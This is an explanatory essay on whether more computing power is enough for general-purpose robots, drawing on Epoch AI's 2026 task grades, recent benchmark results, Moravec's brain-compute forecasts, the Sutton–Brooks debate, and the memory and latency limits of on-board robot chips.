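# Is More Computing Power Enough for General-Purpose Robots?

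## What general robotic intelligence means and how close robots are

General-purpose robots are machines that could do most of the physical work people do, from cooking and cleaning to loading trucks and wiring buildings. None exists yet. Today's robots are specialists. Most follow a fixed script in a factory, and a smaller number vacuum floors, drive taxis or move boxes. Researchers have begun to replace the scripts with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Chatbots run on the same kind of network, and they improved greatly as their makers devoted more computing power to them. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, so some people expect robot intelligence to improve with it. Others dispute whether that growth is necessary for general-purpose robots, sufficient, or neither.

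Forecasts of when household or general-purpose robots will arrive have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects published examples. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues nonetheless think the evidence has changed. Judging whether they are right takes some knowledge of how robots work.

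### How a learning robot works

A learning robot runs a loop. Its sensors record camera images, the angle of each joint, and on some machines the force at the wrist or fingertips. A program called the policy, usually a neural network, turns these readings into a movement command. Motors carry out the command, the arm and the objects shift a little, and the sensors take new readings. The cycle repeats, often many times a second, until the task ends. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this continuous feedback in its definition of the field. Feedback lets a policy correct a slipping grip. But a bad movement also changes the situation the policy faces next, and some mistakes, like dropping a glass, can't be corrected.

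Many policies learn by imitating examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how engineers make these examples. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and its movements. During training, the network receives the images and state from one recorded moment and predicts the next movement, such as a set of joint angles. The training program compares the prediction with what the person actually did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If o is the images and state, a is the person's movement and π_θ is a policy with adjustable settings θ, training searches for the θ that brings π_θ(o) as close as possible to a, averaged over all the recorded moments. The recordings fit the robot well because the robot itself made the movements, but they are expensive because each hour of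 data requires a robot and an operator. The operator also often cannot feel what the gripper touches.

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task without a recording to copy, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring movements more likely.

Engineers once trained a separate policy for each task. The leading companies now start with pretraining, a long first stage on large and varied data, and follow it with fine-tuning, a short stage on data for one task or one robot. The result is a robot foundation model. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which the AI company Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. Others are built from video generators or trained on huge numbers of simulated robots. The best evidence that broad pretraining helps comes from a Toyota Research Institute study cited in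 *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). The institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with single-task specialists over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

A newer approach replaces the special robot policy with a general language model that was not built for robots. The model reads images from the camera and writes code that moves the robot.

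All of these methods use compute, the amount of calculation, both in training and on board the robot. Training compute is a total, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and a company can spread it over weeks in a data centre. On-board compute is a rate, because the robot's own computer has to finish each pass through the policy before the scene changes too much, using only the power the battery can spare. A policy that is easy to train can therefore still be too large to run on the robot. Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.5 ran out of memory on a small on-board computer with 8 gigabytes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Another company, Multiverse Computing, then cut the model by 60% to make it fit. A robot can instead send its images to a distant data centre, but this adds a delay to every cycle. So growth in the world's stock of AI chips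 raises training compute directly, but helps on-board compute only as far as small, low-power chips improve too.

### What counts as general

General robotic intelligence means the ability of one system to do most physical tasks people do, reliably and at useful speed, in places and with objects it has not encountered before. A machine can do well on some of these dimensions and badly on others. Another dimension is the range of robot bodies one system can control. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that the company wants one AI that can move between many bodies. This would be useful, but a system that could do everything else with a single body would still meet the definition.

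A factory welding arm can quickly and reliably weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, but it can't handle other tasks, places or objects. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job as well, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on research by Anthropic.

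The robot vacuum reverses the pattern, since it works in homes its makers never saw but does only one task. A robotaxi handles much more variety in places and objects, because streets are unpredictable, and its mistakes can kill. But it too has only one task, which, like vacuuming, doesn't require grasping objects, and its operators keep it within mapped districts.

Towel folding is the hardest of the four to classify. The French company Gobano Robotics ran a purpose-built robot for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, where it pulled white towels from a heap and folded them. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports a 99.5% success rate and output equal to 68% of a human worker's. The policy handles variety because every towel lands in a different shape, but the task, the room and the type of object stay fixed. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*,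 notes that roboticists sometimes call such work "variational automation" and place it between rigid factory automation and general-purpose robots.

The definition should include reliability as a separate criterion because errors compound. If a chore has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot cannot recover from a failure, it will complete the chore only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the chore about 90% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can avoid many of these failures, which is why Gobano treats self-correction as a core part of its system.

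The words "one system" in the definition also matter. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which make up 34% of all working hours. But that share combines what all kinds of specialized robots can do, mostly in limited settings, and no single robot comes close to it.

### Necessary, sufficient, and by when

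Compute is necessary for general robotic intelligence if no robot could have that intelligence without enough compute. It is sufficient if enough compute would produce general robotic intelligence with nothing else added. A robot needs motors to move, for example, but adding more motors would not teach it to cook, so motors are necessary but not sufficient. Some compute is necessary because a robot's policy is a calculation, but it is unknown how much is needed or whether any amount would be sufficient.

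People often confuse this issue with a separate one, the difference between the level of compute and its rate of growth. Suppose, for illustration, that general-purpose robots need a million times today's training compute. If compute doubles every d years, growing by a factor of F takes d × log₂F years. A million is about 2²⁰, so if compute doubles every year, reaching that level takes about 20 years. If compute instead grows each year by today's amount, it reaches twice today's level after one year, three times after two, and a million times after 999,999 years.

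Despite that contrast, exponential growth matters only if there is a deadline. Steady growth eventually reaches the same level, and would also do so in 20 years if each year added 50,000 times the starting amount. A finished policy would perform the same however the chips had accumulated. The claim that robots need exponential growth in compute is therefore incomplete without a date. Annual doubling also leaves most of the gain to the end. If it stopped after 15 of the 20 years, compute would have grown about 33,000-fold, or about 3% of the target.

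The claim that more compute is enough for general-purpose robots has versions that differ greatly in strength. Strict sufficiency holds that more compute is enough with today's methods, data and robot bodies. This version is the easiest to test, because engineers can keep those three fixed, train with more compute and measure how far the errors fall. Sufficiency through simulation holds that compute is enough because it can generate the experience robots lack, by letting them practise in simulated worlds. Whether this is true depends on how closely those worlds match real ones.

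Sufficiency through AI research is the claim that compute is enough because it yields AI that solves the other problems, including by developing better hands, sensors and training methods. This version could be true even if the other two are false. It is also the hardest to refute, since its defenders can say that a future AI will solve any remaining problem. The fair test is to ask what that AI would still need besides compute, such as factories, materials and experiments that take time to run in the physical world.

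### Epoch AI's survey of February 2026

Demonstration videos are a bad guide to how far robots have come. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene its makers arranged to avoid trouble, with cuts that hide how slow the robot is. Rivière and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, tried to avoid this problem by choosing the tasks first and then looking for the best evidence on each.

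*Is More Computing Power Enough for General-Purpose Robots?* grades robots on 14 tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. It selects tasks that are economically important, require skills useful in other work, and have enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. It counts only autonomous robots, which perceive, decide and act without human control, so it excludes scripted factory arms and teleoperated humanoids. Robots can have any type of body, and each task's grade is based on the robot that did it best. For each task, the paper considers reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and operating limits, and transfer, which means success on objects, places, tasks or robots absent from the training data.

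Their scale has five grades. At "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots can perform individual skills, but only under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means robots show most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled surroundings. "Pilot deployment" is real use within a limited area or scope, and "production deployment" is commercial use with proven economic value.

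| Task | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Production deployment | Robots do it in working warehouses |
| Maneuver underwater | Production deployment | Commercial vehicles inspect pipes and seabeds |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot deployment | Airport and hospital robots cover most parts; no single robot does all |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
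| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Good on simple items, weaker on varied clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots do separate parts, none the whole |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Success only at open, accessible ports |
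| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | No transfer to new keys, locks or earphones |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no transfer to new plants |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One robot places one type of plank |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot learns new recipes from a few examples |

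Navigation is further along because small errors matter less. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking is easier for a different reason, which is that the owner can design the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows objects from books to bags of Skittles at close to human speed, in a zone without people, and requests help with the rare item it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, although an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in such warehouses above 99%.

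A robot's grade on laundry depends heavily on how varied the items are. DYNA Robotics had already folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing on quality. But the task as Rivière and Denain defined it also includes trousers, sweaters and sheets. Physical Intelligence's success rate fell from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on harder items such as jeans. In kitchens, a robot from the company Figure loaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash, but it did not handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's arms wiped counters and scrubbed a greasy pan, but nobody had combined these abilities to clean a whole kitchen.

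One research group's robot plugged in cables with four types of rigid plug, succeeding every time and taking 27 seconds per plug. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. Neither task involved working inside a cramped computer case, where the robot can barely see. The furniture robot, from Berkeley, held planks while a person drove in all the screws, and the final plank had purpose-built handles. Cooking robots could grill meat or make a peanut butter sandwich, but people had already done the peeling and cutting in demonstrations by the most capable ones.

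The grades reflect more than the difficulty of each task. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that they set an unusually high bar for cooking by requiring the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, a requirement that doesn't apply to picking items in a warehouse. Much of the evidence also comes from companies' own videos. The overall pattern holds despite both problems because it also appears within single tasks. For example, the same robot does well on towels and worse on jeans.

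Their main finding is that robots' limited ability to transfer skills to new tasks and settings is the main obstacle. Most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume transfer without evidence. Factories can use robots that lack this ability, but households need it because nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans. The exceptions were laundry and tidying, where robots had some success in unseen homes and with new items.

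They were less worried about speed. They found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but argued that a 20-hour working day compensates. It does so only partly, because 20 hours at a third of human speed equals less than seven hours of human work, and at a tenth of human speed it equals two. The argument is stronger in a home, where the owner can leave the robot to work unattended.

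### Movement since February

Warehouse handling kept the same grade, though its scale grew. Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes by December 2026 and were adding about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Gobano's 18-hour laundry shift is a second strong result for folding towels. At 68% of human output, it equals about 12 hours of folding by a person. The assessment for mixed clothing doesn't change, because the shift covered only towels.

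Better evidence on tidying is now available. Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded on only 56% of tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). It succeeded 67% of the time at making beds and 40% at tidying toys. Rivière and Denain had suggested that a robot would need more than 90% reliability at laundry and cleaning to open a large consumer market. Home robots are already on sale, but they are not necessarily autonomous. The home robot Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it, DeGeurin notes. In ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), the maker of another robot advertises a wide range of skills, including loading washers, folding towels, chopping vegetables and stocking shelves. Success rates in unfamiliar places would show whether the robot has the breadth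 that the definition requires.

The larger change came from general language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single item of laundry to stay in the washing machine. This test, which included new scenes by design, showed the same split between moving around and handling objects that Rivière and Denain had found in February.

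Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the steepest gains. Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, tracked five benchmarks from January 2025. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Language models took the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. On one benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground projects that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if the recent pace holds, and about a quarter if progress returns to its two-year trend. Three months of data gives little basis for choosing between these projections.

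The cause of the jump matters to the dispute about compute. These models control robots by writing code, and across 21 of them, better coders usually make better robot controllers. The newest leaders do not fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and the gap is still 362 points after also adjusting for general intelligence. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. Playground believes that the laboratories have been fine-tuning their models specifically for robot use, but concedes that public results cannot yet establish the cause. If that belief is right, a good part of the autumn's progress came from training aimed at robots, and general growth in model ability alone would not have produced it.

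## The argument that computing power sets the pace

The best-known case for computing power as the driver of robotics comes from Hans Moravec, who began programming computers to see in the early 1970s and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. The arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", wrote Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*. His argument has three premises:

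1. It is possible to measure the work of a nervous system in computer instructions per second.
2. Cheap machines will reach the human figure in the 2020s.
3. Capable software will follow soon after the hardware.

Each premise could be true without the others. If only the last one is false, a robot could carry as much computing power as a human brain and still be unable to load a dishwasher.

### From the retina to the whole brain

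Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

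1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied again:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The second multiplication is the weaker one, because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much calculation per cubic centimetre as the retina. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) calls it "a risky extrapolation". *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's own estimates changed. In 1974 he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got 10¹² operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those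 in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work that would have required a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the agreement adds little support for his estimate.

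More than two decades later, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried several methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He relied most on estimating how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. On that basis, he considered it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

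If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's estimate falls within this range, at a tenth of the 10¹⁵ figure. That is respectable for a calculation based on a piece of tissue less than a centimetre square, but it isn't strong confirmation. Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the rest of the brain differs from it and partly because nobody knows how many operations a full replica of the retina would need. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers. Carlsmith also asked readers not to put too much confidence in any of his figures.

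So the first premise holds as a rough estimate, but it is too rough to date the arrival of brain-scale hardware. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Even if computing power were certain to double every year, the predicted date would be uncertain by about 13 years.

### Cheap machines in the 2020s

Moravec thought machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer to do a person's job. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Extending this trend, he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

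Jetson Thor, a current computer for humanoids and other robots, is a good test of this argument. It is sold by NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives its official rating as up to 2,070 trillion operations per second. At face value, that is 20 times Moravec's estimate for the brain.

The two units are not the same, however. The rating counts FP4 operations, which work on four-bit numbers that can have at most 16 values. It also assumes a "sparse" network, in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. For an ordinary network the rating is 1,035 trillion. An instruction in MIPS, by contrast, represents work "like adding two 10-digit numbers", in Moravec's words, and a 10-digit number takes about 33 bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares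 chips on 32-bit operations to avoid this problem, since newer chips are often faster in less precise formats.

Epoch AI's conversion multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. This gives 1,035 trillion × 4, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁵, for Thor and 10¹⁴ × 33, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁵, for the brain estimate. Thor's lead over the brain estimate shrinks from 20 times to about 1.25 times, which makes Thor equivalent to some 125 million MIPS.

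Even this conversion overstates Thor's general computing power, because its speed is for the bulk arithmetic of neural networks, while a general-purpose instruction can do many other things. Moravec had the same problem rating Deep Blue, which he put at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for everything else. Most new robot policies are neural networks, so the higher figure for Thor is the relevant one.

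The Thor developer kit costs $3,499, according to It's FOSS's *2070 TFLOPS on the Edge*. A thousand dollars in 1998 is worth roughly $2,000 today. The forecast of processing power was therefore very good for a 27-year extrapolation, since it got the decade right and the price within a factor of two.

Moravec's prediction was much less accurate for memory. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), and he argued that a machine needs memory in proportion to its speed. Thor has 128 gigabytes, about one eight-hundredth of that. By his estimates, cheap machines are fast enough to match the brain but have too little memory.

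### How fast chips are improving now

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, has long distrusted forecasts of this kind. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he complained of hysteria about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. *MIT Technology Review* published the essay a month later, with a summary of his argument that began with "mistaken extrapolations". In *A Better Lesson* (2019), Brooks gave a specific reason for doubt. Some computer architects, he wrote, were reporting that the doubling time for calculation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty.

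That has not happened for AI chips. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Brooks did expect architects to compensate with chips specialized for neural networks. Part of the gain comes from using numbers with fewer bits, although Epoch AI's measure corrects for that.

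Headlines about AI chips usually concern the total computing power sold, which is a different quantity from the one Moravec tracked. In October 2026 Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023 but faster than the annual doubling that Moravec saw in the 1990s. The faster growth does not support his argument, because the total also rises when companies buy more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, attribute part of the growth to Broadcom, which doubled its shipments of Google's AI processors in a single quarter.

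The right measure of "cheap machines" is performance per dollar, which Epoch AI found rose about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 2.5-fold growth in total capacity therefore implies that spending on chips has been growing by roughly 70% a year. More than half of the growth in capacity comes from larger budgets, which can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the factor of 10,000 in Carlsmith's range corresponds to 23 years of progress rather than 13.

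### Whether software follows

Moravec thought the history of AI was a natural experiment that showed what faster computers contributed, because researchers had not always had them. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell, research groups multiplied, and the groups used the savings from cheaper computers to buy more machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country.

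Robot vision improved as computers got faster. At 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of grey, and at 100 it could follow a road. Some programs could already do their task and needed only a faster computer. One kind could find parts in a cluttered bin but took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work takes less than four seconds.

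In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) describes a case from his own work. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles using a 1-MIPS computer. It tracked a few dozen points on the objects around it. Twenty years later his laboratory used a 1,000-MIPS computer to build dense, almost photographic 3D maps from a similar number of images. The computer was a thousand times faster, but in 1992 Moravec had also found programming tricks that cut the computation needed for such maps a hundredfold. Without them, the same program would have needed 100,000 MIPS. The case is good evidence that more computing power was necessary and that better programming also contributed.

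Moravec's forecasts with specific dates are a harder test of the argument. He expected four generations of "universal robots", each with more computing power than the one before. In 2000 he suggested that the first might appear by 2010. In 2003 he moved that date to 2020 and raised the computing power required for all four generations.

| Generation | Expected ability | MIPS (2000 version) | MIPS (2003 version) | Date (2003 version) |
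|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Almost any simple chore, if someone programs it | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2020 |
| Second | Learns from success and failure | 100,000 | 300,000 | About 2033 |
| Third | Rehearses tasks in simulation | 5 million | 10 million | About 2043 |
| Fourth | Abstracts and generalizes | 100 million | 300 million | About 2053 |

The first generation did not arrive by 2020, and a shortage of computing power can't explain why. In 2003 ordinary PCs had about 1,000 MIPS. Even at the slow postwar rate of one doubling every two years, they would have passed the required 10,000 MIPS by about 2010. Thor exceeds that requirement more than ten thousandfold. Yet in September 2026 Figure's robots failed at 44% of their tasks in unfamiliar homes.

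Moravec also got the order wrong in which abilities would arrive. Robots today learn from success and failure, and practise in simulation. The language models that control some of them reason about abstract problems far better than he expected of any machine before mid-century. Yet the same kind of model got five dishes into a rack in 90 attempts. If computing power determined when each ability arrived, simple chores should have come first.

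Moravec's forecasts were more accurate about movement than about chores that require an arm, where they failed. In 2003 he imagined small vacuum cleaners that would learn their way around a home, clean while the owner was out and return to a dock to recharge, at a consumer price within ten years. Such machines are now ordinary. Software followed the growth in computing power for tasks where the robot mainly had to know its position and avoid obstacles.

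### The insect test

He also claimed that personal computers in 1999 matched the nervous systems of insects, which allows a more demanding comparison. This claim follows from the brain estimate. If 100 billion neurons are equivalent to 100 million MIPS, one neuron is equivalent to about 1,000 instructions per second, and a housefly's 100,000 neurons are equivalent to 100 MIPS. If software follows soon after hardware, robots with the abilities of a fly should have appeared in the early 2000s.

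Moravec thought the best example of insect-like behaviour at the time was RoboCup, the robot football tournament. The field was a uniform green and the ball bright orange to make them easy for the robots to find. At the first tournament, in 1997, finding the ball and pushing it was a major accomplishment. By 2003 the best teams could block and even pass. The industrial robots of the period, running at 10 MIPS, followed a few hand-picked landmarks. A blocked corridor or a shifted bar code could confuse them, and Moravec compared them to ants stuck on a circular scent trail and moths trapped by streetlights.

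The comparison is generous to robots. A housefly takes off, lands upside down on a ceiling, dodges a hand, and finds food and a mate in a kitchen it has never been in, where nobody has marked the food to make it easier to find. No robot running on a 1999 computer did anything comparable, and even now no robot feeds and maintains itself in surroundings that nobody has prepared.

The comparison isn't wholly fair to robots, which can read signs and sort parcels, as no insect can. Robots also face a stricter standard of reliability. A fly species survives if enough flies do, whereas customers in the 1990s rejected robots that got stuck in a corner after a month of flawless work. Brooks argues in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* that most AI products have had a person nearby to make up for their failures, while a robot in the physical world often does not.

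Still, the fly is a problem for the argument however one explains the gap. The figure of 100 MIPS may be far too low for a fly's nervous system, but then the conversion from the retina is wrong and the human figure is probably too low as well. The figure may instead be right and nobody has written the software in 27 years, which would contradict the third premise. Or much of the fly's ability may lie in its body and senses, in which case counting instructions measures only part of what a robot needs.

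### Theory, general methods and data

The opposite view was common when Moravec was a student. According to Moravec, his Stanford adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. This was reasonable in the 1970s, when programs on 1-MIPS computers could reason and play games at a modest human level. Vision researchers were less optimistic because they had seen a single image fill a computer's memory.

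McCarthy was almost certainly wrong about speed. On the conversion above, one second of Thor's work at full speed would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about four years. An undiscovered theory might conceivably let a robot manage with 1 MIPS, but nothing in the past fifty years suggests it. He has a stronger case that something besides speed was missing, since cheap computers long ago passed the requirement for the first universal robots and the robots did not appear, but this does not establish that the missing thing was theory.

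Moravec replied that progress needs no great theories, because evolution reached intelligence through small steps and engineers could do the same. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later made a stronger reply in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Building in what researchers know about a problem helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes the earlier one. He singles out search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

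Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs based on massive search beat those that relied on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, after researchers had put great effort into avoiding search. If Sutton is right, there is reason to expect robot software to improve as hardware does. Engineers would only have to find a method that can learn to fold a shirt when given enough computation, rather than work out how to fold it themselves. But the gap between chess and Go suggests that this may not happen soon.

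Brooks answered within a week. His main objection was that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, applied in different places. People designed the structure of successful image-labelling networks so that they recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. If a network had to learn this, training would take far more computation. People also choose the network's layout and training procedure, and they collect and label the examples. Brooks cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red. If engineers fix the error with a huge new set of labelled images, Brooks argued, they are building in human knowledge as much as if they had programmed the network to recognize red.

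Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton compares general methods with hand-built ones, while Brooks counts the total human effort that either kind requires. A general method can outperform a hand-built one and still need a great deal of human work. Recent robot results fit both accounts. General language models now outrank every dedicated robot policy on Playground's benchmarks, as Sutton would predict. But Playground suspects that the leading models owe part of their advantage to training aimed at robots. If so, human work has again shifted to another part of the process, as Brooks would expect. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as denying that humanoid robots are about to replace people in physical jobs.

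*The Bitter Lesson* contains almost nothing about data. Sutton mentions "huge training sets" once, in the passage on speech recognition, and does not discuss where they come from. This hardly matters for his examples. A Go program can turn computation into data by playing against itself millions of times, and every game is genuine experience because the rules of Go are complete and exact. Speech recognition systems could learn from recordings of people talking. But a robot has no exact rules for how a wet plate or a tangled cable will behave, and there is no comparable archive of robot movements. The essay therefore can't support the claim that compute is sufficient for robots without a further premise about where their experience will come from.

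People who want to fill the gap with simulation will find little support in Sutton's later views. In a lecture covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that AI needs data that come from experience and are not static. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a machine has to keep learning from the world itself.

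Moravec's argument that hardware sets the pace comes with a large qualification, because he did not think computing power would do everything. He expected the third generation of robots to rehearse tasks in simulators, and he warned that building the simulators would take many organizations, thousands of programmers, and robots sent out to gather experience.

### Milliseconds and watts

Computing power still limits robots directly in one place, on board the robot itself. Moravec expected large computers at the factory to do the training and copy the results into robots with less powerful processors, much as companies do now.

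A network's speed on board depends heavily on how fast the computer can read its memory. To produce an output, a typical network has to read all of its adjustable settings from memory, however quickly the chip can multiply. Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, so a network that filled its 128 gigabytes could run only about twice a second, while one of 10 gigabytes could run up to 27 times. Maheshwari reports that on Thor, a Llama language model with 8 billion settings produced 151 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while one with 70 billion produced fewer than 13. Engineers can reduce the slowdown with networks that use only some of their settings at each step. A Qwen model of this type, with 30 billion settings in total, produced 226 tokens per second on Thor, against 79 for a conventional one of similar size.

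The same tests included a robot policy, GR00T N1.5, which is NVIDIA's own foundation model for humanoids. It reached 41.5 outputs per second on Thor and 15.2 on Orin, the previous robot computer. NVIDIA labels these figures "output tokens/sec", a unit made for text, so they may not equal how many times per second the robot can react. If each output is one full pass through the policy, a pass takes about 24 milliseconds on Thor and 66 on Orin.

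Operation counts are also a poor guide to how fast a particular model will run. NVIDIA advertises up to 7.5 times as much AI compute on Thor as on Orin, but GR00T N1.5 ran only 2.7 times as fast. Part of the advertised gain comes from four-bit arithmetic, which is new on Thor. In data centres, raw compute can understate the gain. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw compute, which rose 2.6 times.

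Delay matters because the robot keeps moving while it calculates. A hand travelling at half a metre per second covers about one centimetre in 24 milliseconds. NVIDIA also timed two general models of about 3 billion parameters each, with 16 requests running at once on Thor, and both produced their first token in well under 200 milliseconds. But even in 100 milliseconds, the same hand would move 5 centimetres, enough to knock over the glass it was reaching for.

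Engineers therefore divide the work. In the design that Maheshwari describes, a fast controller manages the robot's movements, a slower layer handles perception and planning, and the slowest layer reasons about the whole task. Many policies also issue a short sequence of movements in each pass, so the arm does not have to wait between passes. Both methods let a robot use a larger model than it could run in the fastest loop. But if a plate starts to slip mid-sequence, the large model will not react until its next pass.

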